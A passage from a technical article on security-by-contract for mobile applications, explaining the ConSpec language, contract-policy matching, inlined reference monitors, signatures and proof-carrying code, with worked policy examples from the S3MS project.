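# ConSpec and security-by-contract: declaring, checking and enforcing what an application may do

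## Why mobile applications were given contracts

Security-by-contract is a procedure for running downloaded applications on a mobile device when the owner has no reason to trust their developers. Each application comes with a contract, a formal statement of everything it might do with sensitive functions such as text messaging, network connections and the address book. Before installation, the device compares the contract with its own policy, a formal statement of the behaviour it accepts. If the policy allows everything the contract allows, the application runs unchanged. If not, the device can still run it with a built-in monitor that halts it at the first forbidden act. The European research project S3MS (Security of Software and Services for Mobile Systems) developed the procedure between about 2006 and 2008. Contracts and policies are both written in ConSpec (Contract Specification Language),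 which Aktug and Naliuka introduced in *ConSpec* (2007).

### What a signature allowed

By about 2006, phones could run downloaded programs. The most widely deployed platform for these programs was Java Micro Edition (Java ME), a version of Java for small devices, according to a comparison of mobile platforms by Nokia Research Center (2011). Microsoft's rival platform was Windows CE with its .NET Compact Framework. Both relied on code signing, in which a developer or certifier signs a program with a private key, and the device uses the matching public key to check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since.

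On Java ME, what a program could do then depended almost entirely on who had signed it. According to Martinelli, Massacci and colleagues, a program could perform any security-relevant action if its signer was on the device's list of trusted parties, while a program from an unknown provider needed the user to approve each such action at a prompt.

Windows CE, in its stricter mode, divided programs in much the same way, as Desmet, Joosen and colleagues explain in *Security by Contract on the .NET Platform*. A program whose signature traced back to a certificate in the trusted store had full access to the device, while one whose signature traced back to the untrusted store could not use a fixed set of sensitive services. If the signature was missing or invalid, or the signer was unknown, the system asked the user whether to run the program, and an approved program ran with the same restrictions.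 Desktop .NET had finer control through code access security, which gives different programs different permissions. The .NET Compact Framework lacked this feature, and Microsoft instructed developers in *Security Considerations for Devices* to remove the permission code when converting a desktop program.

Many useful applications fit neither group. *Provably correct inline monitoring for multithreaded Java-like programs* (Dam, Jacobs and colleagues, 2010) gives three examples from the S3MS case studies. A multiplayer game has to connect players to each other or to a game server. A traffic-jam reporter reads the GPS receiver and exchanges traffic information with a server. A social application shows users where their friends are. A strict sandbox, a closed environment without access to sensitive functions, makes all three useless, but full access is far more than any of them needs. With full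 access, for example, the traffic reporter could also send text messages at the owner's expense.

Even an owner who trusted an application's signer could not set conditions on what the application did. *Security-by-Contract* (Dragoni, Massacci and colleagues, 2007) imagines an application for paying parking meters on a phone with a payment service. The user could not stop it from making large payments as well. Someone might also think highly of a games company but want to rule out games that keep running once the battery is below 20 percent, and the phones had no setting for that.

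A signature showed that a program came from the signer's own software house, or that the signer vouched for it. The researchers' main complaint was that nobody had defined what the vouching covered. Desmet and colleagues point to known malware that carried a commercial certifier's signature and would have passed the Windows CE checks. Certification was also expensive, which hurt the small companies that wrote many mobile applications. In the view of Dragoni and colleagues, developers who signed took on unlimited liability because they had no way to declare what their code would do.

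Fabio Massacci, the Trento professor who coordinated S3MS, blamed this arrangement for the shortage of mobile software. In the interview article *Nomadic devices, the freedom to compute* (2008), he observed that a new phone had more computing power than a late-1980s PC but almost no third-party programs. He probably overstated the security model's role in the shortage. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 with signed and centrally reviewed applications, and it filled up quickly without contracts. The complaint about what a signature means does not depend on the shortage, though, and it is the better argument for the project.

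### The S3MS project

According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, S3MS aimed to open phones and handheld computers to third-party applications "beyond the sandbox model" without giving up security or privacy. The project meant to add to existing protections rather than replace them. The University of Trento coordinated it, and CORDIS lists twelve other participants. KTH in Stockholm and the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven did much of the published work on monitoring. Industrial partners included DoCoMo's European laboratory, a Microsoft innovation centre in Aachen, the French security firm Trusted Logic and the Spanish operator Retevisión Móvil. Massacci also named France Telecom as a partner.

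The European Union's Sixth Framework Programme gave S3MS 2.4 million euros, out of 140 million for 37 projects in the field, according to CORDIS's *Spotlight on EU projects in trust and security*. The *Journal of Computer Security* later picked S3MS as one of six projects for a special issue. The project published a study of security requirements in 2006 and showed a prototype to companies in December 2007. One of its final deliverables, Lundblad's *Prototype Description Report Proof Generator / Verifier* (2008), was due on 29 February 2008 and was delivered two weeks late. By then Massacci was talking about trademarking the name "security-by-contract" and finding investors.

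### Policies, contracts and automata

A platform policy sets an upper limit on what applications may do on a device, while a contract ships with one application and sets an upper limit on what it will do. Desmet and colleagues give the example of an electronic tourist guide that a visitor downloads at a railway station. Its contract limits it to using the navigation system and showing a window on the screen. The visitor's policy forbids network access, and forbids file access outside the application's own installation directory. The contract and policy are compatible, so the guide may run.

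Contracts and policies both concern security-relevant events, which are calls to, or returns from, the system functions they mention. No fixed list of such functions exists. *The S3MS.NET Run Time Monitor* (Desmet, Joosen and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a policy that forbids network connections after an application has read private data. Reading private data and opening a connection are then relevant events, but creating a file is not. Still, according to *Simulation Matching Implementation of Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)* (Massacci and Siahaan, 2009), the things users want to control fall into six groups: services that cost money, network connections, private data, communication with other applications, power consumption, and special hardware such as a camera or GPS receiver.

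To make such limits precise, the project expressed them as security automata. A security automaton is a state machine that reads security-relevant events one at a time and moves from state to state. It has no transition for a forbidden event, and it accepts a sequence of events if it can read the whole sequence. A limit of five text messages a day needs six states, for zero to five messages sent. Each message moves the machine to the next state, and a new day returns it to the state for zero messages. The state for five messages has no transition for "send".

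The logic of the procedure is then short. Write *B* for the set of event sequences that an application can actually produce, *C* for the set that its contract accepts and *P* for the set that the policy accepts. The device's owner wants to know whether *B* ⊆ *P*, that is, whether everything the application can do is acceptable. Answering that directly means analysing the program against each owner's policy, which is too much work for a phone. Security-by-contract splits it in two:

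*B* ⊆ *C* and *C* ⊆ *P*, therefore *B* ⊆ *P*.

The first inclusion concerns the code and its contract, and someone with a powerful computer can establish it once, before the application ships. The second concerns only two fairly small automata, so the phone can check it itself, by a procedure called matching.

When the second inclusion fails, the device needs a reference monitor, a component that intercepts each security-relevant event and lets it through only if the policy allows it. In the design that Martinelli and colleagues built for Java ME, one part intercepts the action and another decides whether the policy permits it in the current state. Two more parts supply the stored values of the policy's variables and the facts about the device, such as the date or battery level, that are needed for this decision.

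### Alice's two applications

Aktug and Naliuka follow two imaginary applications through the whole procedure. Alice has one rule for her phone, which is that an application must not send more than five text messages a day. She wants to install Weather, made by a company named Alpha. Every morning, at an hour she chooses, Weather texts the operator's weather service and displays the forecast it receives. She also wants HappyBirthday, made by another company, Beta. It looks through her address book and texts congratulations to everyone whose birthday it is.

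Neither company knows about Alice's limit, but both know from typical policies that users care how many messages a program sends, so they address this in their contracts. For Alpha this is easy, since Weather sends one message a day. Beta cannot give a number, because it depends on the user's address book. Beta instead promises in its contract that HappyBirthday will send one message to each contact who has a birthday.

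Someone then has to establish that the code keeps to its contract. A trusted third party can analyse the program and sign it together with the contract, or the developer can attach a proof. If the analysis fails, the developer can build in a monitor that enforces the contract. A signature is now a claim that the application respects the contract. This was the central idea of the first security-by-contract paper, in which Dragoni and colleagues proposed that a signature should bind the code to a contract as well as certify its origin. The user still decides whether the contract is good enough, a division of labour that Dam and colleagues stress.

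Alice's phone first checks the evidence that Weather obeys its contract. Massacci and Siahaan put this check before matching. It is needed because a contract is only a claim, and anyone could attach a strict contract to a program that violates it. The phone then matches the contract against Alice's policy. The contract allows one message a day and the policy allows five, so every sequence of events that satisfies the contract also satisfies the policy. The phone therefore installs Weather unmodified and runs it without a monitor.

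HappyBirthday fails the match. If Alice has few friends, it may never try to send six messages in a day, but matching covers every behaviour that the contract allows, and this contract allows six messages on a day with six birthdays. So the phone adds checks to the program around the calls that send messages, a technique known as inlining. These checks form a monitor that enforces Alice's policy, regardless of Beta's contract. The monitor allows five greetings but terminates the program when it tries to send a sixth, so one friend gets no message. On all other days HappyBirthday works as Beta wrote it, only slightly slower.

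Alice's rule limits each application separately, so ten applications could send fifty messages a day in total without breaking it. A limit for the whole phone would need one counter shared by all applications, which ConSpec can also express. In both cases the count has to be saved when a program closes, or HappyBirthday could start again from zero after every restart.

An application with no contract is handled the same way as HappyBirthday. Desmet and colleagues considered this essential, since nearly all existing software would arrive without one. Alice could enforce her five-message limit without contracts by putting a monitor in every application, so the benefit of a contract is mostly that it saves work. An application whose contract matches her policy needs no rewriting on the phone and no checks while it runs, which matters on a small device because processor time drains the battery.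 Alice also learns before installation that Weather will never hit her limit and stop halfway through a task. But she then depends on the evidence that the contract is true. If Weather's contract were false and its certifier careless, the program could send twenty messages a day, with no monitor to stop it.

### Two earlier ideas

Both halves of the procedure had precedents. In 1997 George Necula published proof-carrying code, in which the producer ships a program with a formal proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the program. Finding such a proof can take heavy software and human guidance, but checking one is usually far quicker, which suits phones. S3MS kept the checkable proof but had the developer prove that the program complies with its own contract. Beta can do that without knowing Alice's limit. Lundblad's prototype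 had a desktop program that generated the proofs and a small Java application that verified them on an ordinary phone. In a follow-up paper, *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode* (2010), Dam and Lundblad kept the checking time polynomial in the size of the program.

The other predecessor of security-by-contract is model-carrying code, which R. Sekar and colleagues published in 2003. The producer ships a model of the program's security-relevant behaviour, and the recipient compares the model with a policy before running the program. Bielova, Torre and colleagues acknowledge in *Matching Policies with Security Claims of Mobile Applications* (2008) that the key idea of security-by-contract is similar. S3MS kept the comparison before installation and the use of automata to describe behaviour. Sekar's recipients ran the program under a monitor to make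 sure it followed its model, whereas an S3MS contract comes with a signature or a proof, so a matched application can run without a monitor. The automata also needed changes. Massacci and Siahaan give the example of a rule that an application may open only secure connections after it has read the user's contacts. Written as an ordinary automaton, that rule needs a separate transition for each of the infinitely many possible web addresses.

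## Writing a contract or policy in ConSpec

An author who writes in ConSpec does not draw an automaton. She declares a few variables for the things the automaton has to remember, and then writes rules for the method calls she wants to control. The states and transitions follow from the text. If Alice's limit of five text messages applied to each run of a program instead of each day, it could look like this (the method name is made up):

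```
MAXINT 5
MAXLEN 160
SCOPE Session

SECURITY STATE
  int sent = 0;

BEFORE Sms.Send(string number, string text)
PERFORM
  sent < 5 -> { sent = sent + 1; }
```

### The parts of a specification

`MAXINT` and `MAXLEN` set the largest integer and the longest string. Integers start at zero, so `sent` has six possible values. Because these bounds give every variable a finite number of values, the automaton has a finite number of states, which lets Aktug and Naliuka use standard methods to compare a contract with a policy. The published examples leave out the `MAXINT` and `MAXLEN` lines.

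`SCOPE` determines which events count together. Desmet and colleagues explain three of the four settings with a limit of 1,000 bytes of network traffic. With `Session`, each run of an application may send up to 1,000 bytes. With `Multisession`, all runs of one application share the 1,000 bytes, and with `Global`, all applications on the device share them. If Alice runs two applications three times each, they can send a total of 6,000 bytes under `Session`, 2,000 under `Multisession` and 1,000 under `Global`. The fourth setting, `Object`, takes the name of a class and keeps separate variables for each object of that class, such as one counter per connection. `Multisession` and `Global` also need a list of persistent variables, which keep their values when a program closes. Aktug and Naliuka added these wider scopes because the S3MS case studies had produced many realistic policies about an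 application's whole history, and most policy languages could not distinguish earlier runs from the current one.

`SECURITY STATE` lists the variables with their initial values. They can be booleans, integers or strings, but not objects. These variables let a ConSpec policy keep state, so it can allow a function now and refuse the same function later. Desmet and colleagues regard this as the critical difference from code access security, which can only allow or refuse a particular library function.

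The rules are written as event clauses. Each clause begins with a modifier that sets when it applies. `BEFORE` applies when the program is about to call the method. `AFTER` applies when the method has returned normally, so the clause can also use the returned value. `EXCEPTIONAL` applies when the method has thrown an exception, which is an error signal in Java and .NET. The modifier is followed by the method's signature, which consists of its class, name and argument types. The types are necessary because several methods can share a name. Each method may have only one clause per modifier, so two clauses never apply to the same event.

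A clause then lists guards, each with an update to the variables. Only the first true guard applies. Its update either assigns new values or is `skip`, which changes nothing. The order of the guards can therefore matter. In the 1,000-byte policy, the first guard accepts a call that passes no array, and the second adds the array's length to the bytes already sent. If the guards were reversed, such a call would make the monitor try to measure an array that does not exist.

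If no guard is true, the policy forbids the event. For example, if an application has sent 950 bytes and tries to send 55 more, the total would reach 1,005, so the call fails. An author can add `ELSE` at the end to catch every case the guards missed. This is risky in a `BEFORE` clause, because the clause then permits every call to the method.

An empty clause also differs from a missing one. Dam and Lundblad give the example of a policy that lets a program send a file over Bluetooth only if it is the file the user last approved. A string variable holds the approved file's name. An `AFTER` clause stores the name when the user approves a file, and a `BEFORE` clause compares it with the file that the program wants to send. The policy also has an `EXCEPTIONAL` clause, with no guards, for exceptions raised while asking the user. Without this clause, such an exception would not be a security-relevant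 event and the program could carry on. With the empty clause, the policy forbids the exception because there is no guard that could be true.

### From the text to the automaton

Aktug and Naliuka define a ConSpec automaton as a tuple (*Q*, *A*, *δ*, *q*₀), and each part comes directly from the text.

*Q* is the set of states. A state gives one value to each security state variable, so a policy with two boolean variables has four states. The initial state *q*₀ gives each variable its declared initial value. *Q* is finite but can be very large, since a single string variable of up to ten lower-case letters produces about 147 trillion states.

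The set *A* of security-relevant events consists of a set *K* of calls and a set *R* of returns. A call includes the class, the method, the actual arguments and the heap, the memory where the program keeps its objects. A return also includes the returned value and the heap after the call, with special marks for methods that return nothing and for exceptions. Every combination of arguments is a separate event, so the single line `BEFORE Sms.Send(string number, string text)` covers every possible message to every possible number.

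*δ* is the transition function, which takes a state and an event and gives the next state. To find *δ*(*q*, *a*), take the clause for event *a* and evaluate its guards in state *q* from top to bottom. If guard *i* is the first true one, then

*δ*(*q*, *a*) = *q*′, where *q*′ is the result of applying update *i* to *q*.

If no guard is true, *δ*(*q*, *a*) is undefined, so the automaton has no transition for the event. Each event belongs to exactly one clause, so the order of the clauses makes no difference.

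Now let *L* be the set of event sequences that the automaton can read from *q*₀. One would expect *L* to be the policy, but Aktug and Naliuka use a slightly larger set, which they name the enforcement language:

*L* ∪ *L*·*R*

The second part contains every sequence in *L* followed by one more return, even a forbidden one. This exception is needed because a monitor can detect a call before it happens and prevent it, but detects a return only after the method has finished. It therefore can't keep a forbidden return out of the sequence, but it can prevent any further security-relevant event. In the Bluetooth example, a program may end with an exception while asking the user, but it may not send a file afterwards. *Provably Correct Runtime Monitoring* (Aktug, Dam and Gurov, 2008) gets the same result by adding a dead state, which the automaton enters after a forbidden return and cannot leave.

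### A policy for files and connections

Aktug and Naliuka's main example combines two rules. An application must not overwrite local files, and once it has opened an existing file, it needs the user's approval before it opens a connection. With some of the names changed, the policy is:

```
SCOPE Session
SECURITY STATE
  bool opened = false;
  bool approved = false;

BEFORE File.Open(string name, string mode, string use)
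PERFORM
  mode.equals("CreateNew") -> { skip; }
  mode.equals("Open") && use.equals("OpenRead")
    -> { opened = true; }

BEFORE Connection.Open(string kind, string target)
PERFORM
  !opened -> { approved = false; }
  opened && approved -> { approved = false; }

AFTER string reply = GUI.AskConnect()
PERFORM
  reply.equals("Yes") -> { approved = true; }
```

The exclamation mark means "not" and the double ampersand means "and". The table follows six short programs through the automaton, with each state written as (opened, approved). All six start in (false, false).

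| What the program does | States after the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Connects | (false, false) | Allowed, any number of times |
| Opens an existing file for writing | none | Stopped before the file opens |
| Reads a file, connects | (true, false) | Stopped before the connection |
| Reads a file, asks, gets "Yes", connects twice | (true, false), (true, true), (true, false) | First connection allowed, second stopped |
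| Asks, gets "No" | none | Program ends |
| Asks, gets "Yes", reads a file, connects | (false, true), (true, true), (true, false) | Allowed |

The first four outcomes are what Aktug and Naliuka wanted. The policy has no explicit rule against overwriting, but it forbids opening an existing file for writing because that call satisfies neither file guard. In the fourth program, each approval allows only one connection because the update for `Connection.Open` sets `approved` back to false. Aktug and Naliuka point this out in a shorter version of their paper.

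The fifth outcome is probably a mistake. The clause for the user's reply has one guard, for "Yes", and no `ELSE`, so the automaton has no transition when the user answers "No". The enforcement language allows the reply as a last event, but nothing security-relevant may follow it, and Aktug and Naliuka's monitor terminates a program as soon as no guard holds. A user who declines a connection therefore also shuts down the application, even if the program has not opened any file and could have connected without asking. The two rules, as stated in words, do not require this.

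Aktug, Dam and Gurov's version of the policy has a second guard, which sets `approved` to false when the user refuses, so the program can carry on offline. Adding `ELSE -> { skip; }` instead would have been worse than the original problem, because if the user said "Yes" and then "No" before the program connected, `approved` would still be true and the connection would go through. Dam and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the guards of every `AFTER` clause cover all cases, so that a normal return can never violate the policy.

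The added guard still allows the sixth program, which asks for approval before it has read anything, then reads the file and connects. The rule in words requires approval after the file access, and a user might well agree to a connection before a program has read her files but not afterwards. The update for reading a file would also have to set `approved` to false to close this gap.

Aktug, Dam and Gurov also added an `EXCEPTIONAL` clause for `File.Open` whose only guard is the constant `FALSE`. This has the same effect as an empty clause, so an application is not allowed to continue if opening a file throws an exception. The rule is strict, since a program that looks for a settings file before creating one could easily cause such an exception.

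### The chess contract

A contract gives the same language a different job, because its author already knows what the program does. Dam and colleagues wrote one for a two-player chess game, an S3MS case study on the .NET Compact Framework. Two people can play on one device or on two devices that exchange moves over a network or by text message. Chess games rarely last more than 70 moves per player, and the program stops at 100. A move takes either 20 bytes of network traffic or one text message, so a run needs at most 100 × 20 = 2,000 bytes or 100 messages. The contract, with shorter names, is:

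```
SECURITY STATE
  int bytes = 0;
  int texts = 0;

BEFORE Socket.Send(byte[] data)
PERFORM
  data.Length == 20 && bytes + data.Length <= 2000
    -> { skip; }

AFTER int n = Socket.Send(byte[] data)
PERFORM
  true -> { bytes = bytes + n; }

BEFORE SmsMessage.Send()
PERFORM
  texts <= 100 -> { skip; }

AFTER SmsMessage.Send()
PERFORM
  true -> { texts = texts + 1; }
```

The network limit is correct. Before the *k*-th move, the program has sent 20(*k* − 1) bytes. The guard adds the 20 bytes of the new move and requires 20(*k* − 1) + 20 ≤ 2,000, which is true up to *k* = 100. Move 101 would bring the total to 2,020 bytes, so the contract excludes it.

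The message limit is off by one. `texts` counts only the messages already sent, so it is *k* − 1 before the *k*-th message. The guard requires *k* − 1 ≤ 100, which holds for *k* = 101, so the contract allows 101 messages. The guard should require `texts < 100`.

The contract is still true, because it is an upper bound and the game never sends more than 100 messages. But it would not match the policy of a phone that allows exactly 100, because the contract allows a 101st message that the game never sends. The same mistake in a policy would be more serious, since it would let every application send one message too many.

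Even with the correct guard, the contract would allow more than the game does. The two counters are independent, so one run may use up both the network limit and the message limit, although a game uses only one of the two channels. If every network call reports 20 bytes sent, the automaton can reach 101 values of `bytes` and 102 values of `texts`, or 10,302 states. The extra permission is harmless, because a contract may allow more than the application does, but it makes the contract harder to match with a strict policy.

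If a policy raises its counter in an `AFTER` clause, a message counts only once the method has returned normally. A call that throws an exception isn't counted, even if the message was sent first. In a program with several threads, which run parts of it at the same time, two threads could also both pass the guard before either call raises the counter. Dam and colleagues prevent this with a monitor that handles one security-relevant call at a time. A policy author can also raise the counter in the `BEFORE` clause, as in the five-message policy, but then failed messages count as well.

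### What ConSpec gave up

ConSpec is a cut-down version of PSLang, an earlier language that Úlfar Erlingsson and Fred Schneider developed for monitoring programs while they run. PSLang has the same structure of variables and events, but policy writers express the updates in Java-like code and can use functions and other constructs of a full programming language. A tool can insert this code into an application almost unchanged. However, it is hard to tell which automaton a PSLang policy represents. Erlingsson and Schneider gave no exact method for extracting one, and Aktug and Naliuka argue that without a formal meaning, no one can prove that the inserted monitor is correct. According to Aktug, Dam and Gurov, matching is also undecidable for policies of this kind, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

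ConSpec therefore has no loops in its updates and no arbitrary data types in its state. Aktug writes in *Algorithmic Verification Techniques for Mobile Code* that bounded variables make matching possible, and that simple updates without loops let a tool generate proofs automatically. Dam and Lundblad estimate that ConSpec corresponds roughly to the part of PSLang that deals with method calls and returns. That part can still express every policy that Java's stack inspection can, which decides whether to allow an action by looking at the chain of methods that led to it.

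ConSpec and Polymer, a language from Princeton, differ in what happens after a violation. A Polymer policy is a set of Java classes, and it can respond with a recovery action and then let the program continue. Ligatti (2006), in *Policy Enforcement via Program Monitoring*, describes monitors that take such steps whenever untrusted software attempts something dangerous. If HappyBirthday tries to send its sixth greeting of the day, a Polymer policy could drop the message, warn Alice and let the program finish its other work. A ConSpec monitor ends the program instead. This is a real loss for the user, and a policy author can reduce it only by choosing the rules carefully, as the "No" example shows.

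ConSpec's restrictions allow the same text to serve as a contract, a policy and the basis for a monitor, with the same precise meaning in each. The framework for model-carrying code could test only whether values were equal or different. ConSpec also has arithmetic and comparisons such as "at most", which are needed to express both the chess contract and Alice's limit.

Aktug and Naliuka list which features each task can handle. Static analysis means examining the code before it runs to prove that it keeps its contract.

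| Construct | Static analysis | Monitoring | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Object` and `Session` scopes | yes | yes | yes |
| `Multisession` and `Global` scopes | no | yes | yes |
| Booleans | yes | yes | yes |
| Bounded integers and strings | no | yes | yes |
| Unbounded integers and strings, object references, lists | no | yes | no |
| Assignments | yes | yes | yes |
| Local variables, conditional branches, loops | no | yes | no |

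Monitoring can handle everything, because a monitor only has to deal with the one sequence of events that happens. Matching has to consider all possible sequences, so it needs bounded variables. Static analysis is the most limited, since by this list it can deal with booleans but not even with bounded integers. It could check the file-and-connection policy's two variables but not the chess contract's two counters. A developer would therefore have to justify a number, the most natural kind of promise, in some other way.

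Some rows list possible extensions to ConSpec, namely object references, lists, branches and loops. Aktug and Naliuka thought that object references and lists would help with real-life policies. Even a valid ConSpec policy can be unusable for matching. The grammar allows local variables inside an update, but according to the list, a specification that uses them can no longer take part in matching. The grammar also permits guards that examine objects in the program's memory. A monitor can evaluate these easily, but Aktug and Naliuka warn that such guards make matching undecidable.

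### Where a specification can go wrong

A specification controls only the methods it lists. The chess contract limits the version of `Socket.Send` that takes one argument, a byte array, but the .NET `Socket` class has other `Send` methods that take additional arguments. Since a signature includes the argument types, a program could use one of these to send any amount of data without raising the counter. The 2,000-byte limit also applies only to outgoing data. To rule out a method, an author has to list it with a clause that no call can satisfy, and find every other method that does the same job.

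Even a complete list does not catch every call. Java's reflection feature lets a program choose a method by name while it is running, and a tool that reads the code cannot recognise such a call. Aktug, Dam and Gurov leave reflection out of their analysis. They also treat each system method as a single step, so their analysis misses any calls that one system method makes to another. The system also has to offer suitable methods. Dam and colleagues had to adapt the Bluetooth and user-interface methods slightly before they could conveniently write the Bluetooth policy for a real image-sharing program.

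Guards can only test whether two strings are equal or whether one begins with the other. These tests can restrict a program to one folder or one website, but not to files that end in ".jpg". The second test is also easy to get wrong. One of Dam and colleagues' policies lets a traffic-jam reporter connect only to web addresses that begin with the address of a Yahoo map service. In their description, the required beginning stops at the end of the server's name, so an attacker could set up a server with a longer name that starts with the same characters, and its address would pass the test. A slash after the server's name would prevent this.

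ConSpec has no clock, which is a problem for Alice. In Aktug and Naliuka's definition, a guard can use a call's arguments and result, the fields of the objects involved and the security state, but it cannot read the date. The language therefore cannot directly express their own running example, a limit of five messages per day. An author could add an `AFTER` clause for a system method that returns the date, and reset the counter whenever the date has changed, but the reset would happen only when the application itself called that method. If Weather never called it, it would use up its five messages in five days and then stop working. Later versions were more flexible: Dam and Lundblad allow guards to use values returned by certain test methods, and the .NET monitor of Desmet and colleagues could get facts about the device from a separate service.

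Alice's rule also needs `Multisession` scope. The grammar includes this scope, but Aktug and Naliuka explain monitoring and inlining formally only for `Session`. A shorter version of Aktug and colleagues' work omits the scope declaration, and Dam and Lundblad's proofs likewise cover single runs. They note that policies for individual objects would require tracking object references. The correctness proofs therefore apply to the chess contract and the file-and-connection policy, but not to a count that must persist between runs.

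## Showing that the code keeps its contract

Matching compares a contract with a policy without checking the application's code, so a program with a false contract can pass the match and run without a monitor. The guarantee that the program obeys the policy therefore depends on the evidence for *B* ⊆ *C*, the claim that the program can do only what its contract allows.

The researchers worked on four kinds of evidence. A developer can use static verification or a built-in monitor to make sure that the contract is true. This work happens before the code reaches the phone, so the phone also needs something it can check, either a signature from a party its owner trusts or a formal proof.

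### A signature over code and contract

In the simplest arrangement, the developer gives the application's source code and its contract to a trusted third party. If this certifier can guarantee that the application will not violate the contract, it signs a combined hash (a short fingerprint) of the two, as Desmet and colleagues describe. If the certifier signed them separately, an attacker could pair one program with the contract of another, and both signatures would still be valid.

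Phones already had the cryptography for this. The Mobius project, another European project on Java phone applications, pointed out that a conventional signature identifies who supplied a program. Here, the signer instead states that the code respects its contract. That statement is specific enough to be proved false. If Weather ever sends two messages in a day, a phone bill is enough to show that its certifier's statement was false.

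Dragoni and colleagues wanted a developer's own signature to have this meaning too. That would address their complaint about unlimited liability, because the developer would vouch only for the behaviour listed in the contract. But a developer's signature is weaker evidence than a certifier's, because the procedure is meant for developers whom the phone's owner has no reason to trust.

The .NET prototype used a variant in which the signature refers to a policy instead of a contract. The certifier has a separate key pair for each of its policies. A developer chooses a policy and submits an application. If the application complies, the certifier signs it with the private key for that policy. The administrator of a device that uses the policy installs the corresponding public key on the device. An application may run if its signature is valid under that key.

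The key identifies the policy, so the phone needs neither a contract nor a match. By signing, the certifier vouches for *B* ⊆ *P*. This is easy to implement, but it works only for policies that the certifier offers. If Alice lowered her limit from five messages a day to four, a signature for the five-message policy would no longer help her, and every developer would need a new signature from the certifier. A signed contract would still be useful, because her phone could match it against the new policy.

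A signature of this kind certifies that the application complies with one policy. Desmet and colleagues write that it certifies the application will not harm the device, but that is too strong, because an application can comply with a policy and still do damage that the policy's author did not foresee.

With either variant, the phone can check that the certifier signed, but not how carefully it examined the code. If the certifier is careless or someone steals its key, the phone can accept a false contract.

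### Verifying the code before release

Some promises are easy to verify. If a contract rules out network access and the program has no network code, a reviewer can confirm compliance by reading the code. A limit on bytes written to disk is harder to verify, because the total may depend on loops and on what the user does.

Static verification tries to prove that such promises hold in every possible run. Aktug and Naliuka expected developers or certifiers to do this on powerful machines, with access to the program's source code and specifications. They warned that verification takes substantial resources and often needs human help. For .NET, they proposed translating the contract's automaton into Spec#, an extension of C# in which programmers write conditions into their code and a verifier tries to prove them.

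Huisman and Tamalet, in *A Formal Connection between Security Automata and JML Annotations*, worked out a translation of this kind for Java. Security experts usually describe a limit on a whole program as an automaton or a logical formula, but many verification tools expect conditions on individual methods. JML, the Java Modeling Language, is a notation for writing such conditions as comments in Java code. Their example is a program that may send at most *N* text messages between calls to a method named `reset`. The automaton has a counter *n* and two control points, *s*1 for when the program is not sending anything and *s*2 for when `sendSMS` is running. The translation has three steps:

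1. Add a state named `halted`, with a transition to it for every event that the automaton forbids, such as a call to `sendSMS` when *n* has reached *N*.
2. Express the automaton as annotations. Its control point and counter become ghost variables, which exist only in the specification. When `sendSMS` starts, the control point changes from *s*1 to *s*2 if *n* < *N*, and to `halted` otherwise. A normal return adds one to *n*, while an exception leaves *n* unchanged. The class also gets an invariant, a condition that must keep holding, which is that the control point is not `halted`.
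3. Move these updates from the method's specification into its body.

Huisman and Tamalet used the theorem prover PVS to show that each step preserves the program's behaviour, so a program that never violates the automaton also respects the annotations. Their proofs revealed three complications, though they admit that the algorithm might seem trivial.

The order of evaluation matters. The check for `halted` has to come before the body of `sendSMS`, or it would detect a forbidden message only after the program had sent it. When the method returns, the new invariant has to come before the class's other conditions.

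Another was Java's `finally` block, which runs no matter how the preceding `try` block ends. If a program tries to send a forbidden message inside a `try` block, the checker throws an exception to report the violation. If the `finally` block then throws its own exception, Java discards the first one, and the program can carry on without anyone learning of the violation. Huisman and Tamalet had to exclude programs in which this can happen. They also had to find a convenient way to state that the annotations and the monitor's steps never change the program's own data.

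These proofs concern the translation and do not show that any particular application keeps its contract. To show that, a tool would have to work out from the annotations on `sendSMS` what every method that calls it must guarantee. Huisman had helped develop an algorithm for this, but its correctness proof did not cover branches or instance variables, and almost every real program has both. Huisman and Tamalet's model of Java also left out inheritance and multithreading, and each automaton could monitor only one class.

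A verifier can also fail to prove a contract that is true. Alpha may know that Weather's timer goes off once a day, but a tool has to derive this from the code. Aktug and colleagues discuss a more automatic method called abstraction-carrying code. The developer's machine computes a model of the program by repeating an analysis until the result stops changing, and the recipient can confirm the model by running the analysis only once. But the method handles only policies without state, so it cannot count messages or forbid a connection after a file access.

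### A monitor built in by the developer

Static analysis has trouble with numbers, so a developer may be unable to prove that an application stays within a numeric limit. The developer can instead enforce the limit by building a monitor for the contract into the application. With such a monitor, the chess game cannot send more than 2,000 bytes in a run, even if its programmers miscounted the moves.

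Desmet and colleagues recommend the technique for old applications, which several people may have written over many years. Finding out what such a program does could take a lot of time and money. The developer can instead choose a contract, inline a monitor that enforces it and send the result to a certifier. The monitor does not have to enforce the whole contract. In their example, an application must not use the network or write more than 1,000 bytes to disk. The certifier can see that the application has no network code, so the monitor only has to count the bytes written, but the certificate covers both rules.

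Inlining before release also saves the phone from rewriting a large application, which can be slow. The developer can also test the modified program, which isn't possible when the phone adds the monitor. This helps because inlining can introduce subtle bugs and because, as Vanoverberghe, Piessens and colleagues (2007) observe, security policies on devices make it much harder to build useful and reliable applications. If Beta gave HappyBirthday a limit of five messages a day, Beta would discover in testing that a sixth birthday that day shuts down the program. It could then change the program to ask the user which five friends to greet.

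An inlined monitor fails if it misses a call. In *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, Vanoverberghe and Piessens point out that intercepting every security-relevant event is not trivial in object-oriented code. One difficulty is that the same instruction can run different methods, depending on the class of the target object. The inliner of Aktug and colleagues therefore adds code that tests the object's class at run time.

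A dishonest developer could also leave the monitor out, or include one that never stops anything. The phone still needs evidence that the monitor is there and works.

### A proof that the phone can check

A certifier's signature could provide that reason, but Dam and Lundblad wanted the phone to be able to check for itself. They built on annotations that Aktug and colleagues had defined for Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program. The annotations are valid if and only if the program adheres to a given policy. This holds for every program, with or without a monitor, but no algorithm can check such annotations in all cases. Checking is much easier if the program contains a monitor, because the proof only has to show that the monitor enforces the policy.

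The framework uses two monitors. An inliner adds the embedded monitor to the application as executable code, which keeps its state in a separate class. The ghost monitor exists only as annotations and never runs. Its updates come from the contract, with each `BEFORE` clause placed just before the calls it covers and each `AFTER` clause just after them. If no guard is true, the ghost state becomes ⊥, an error value that no Java variable can have.

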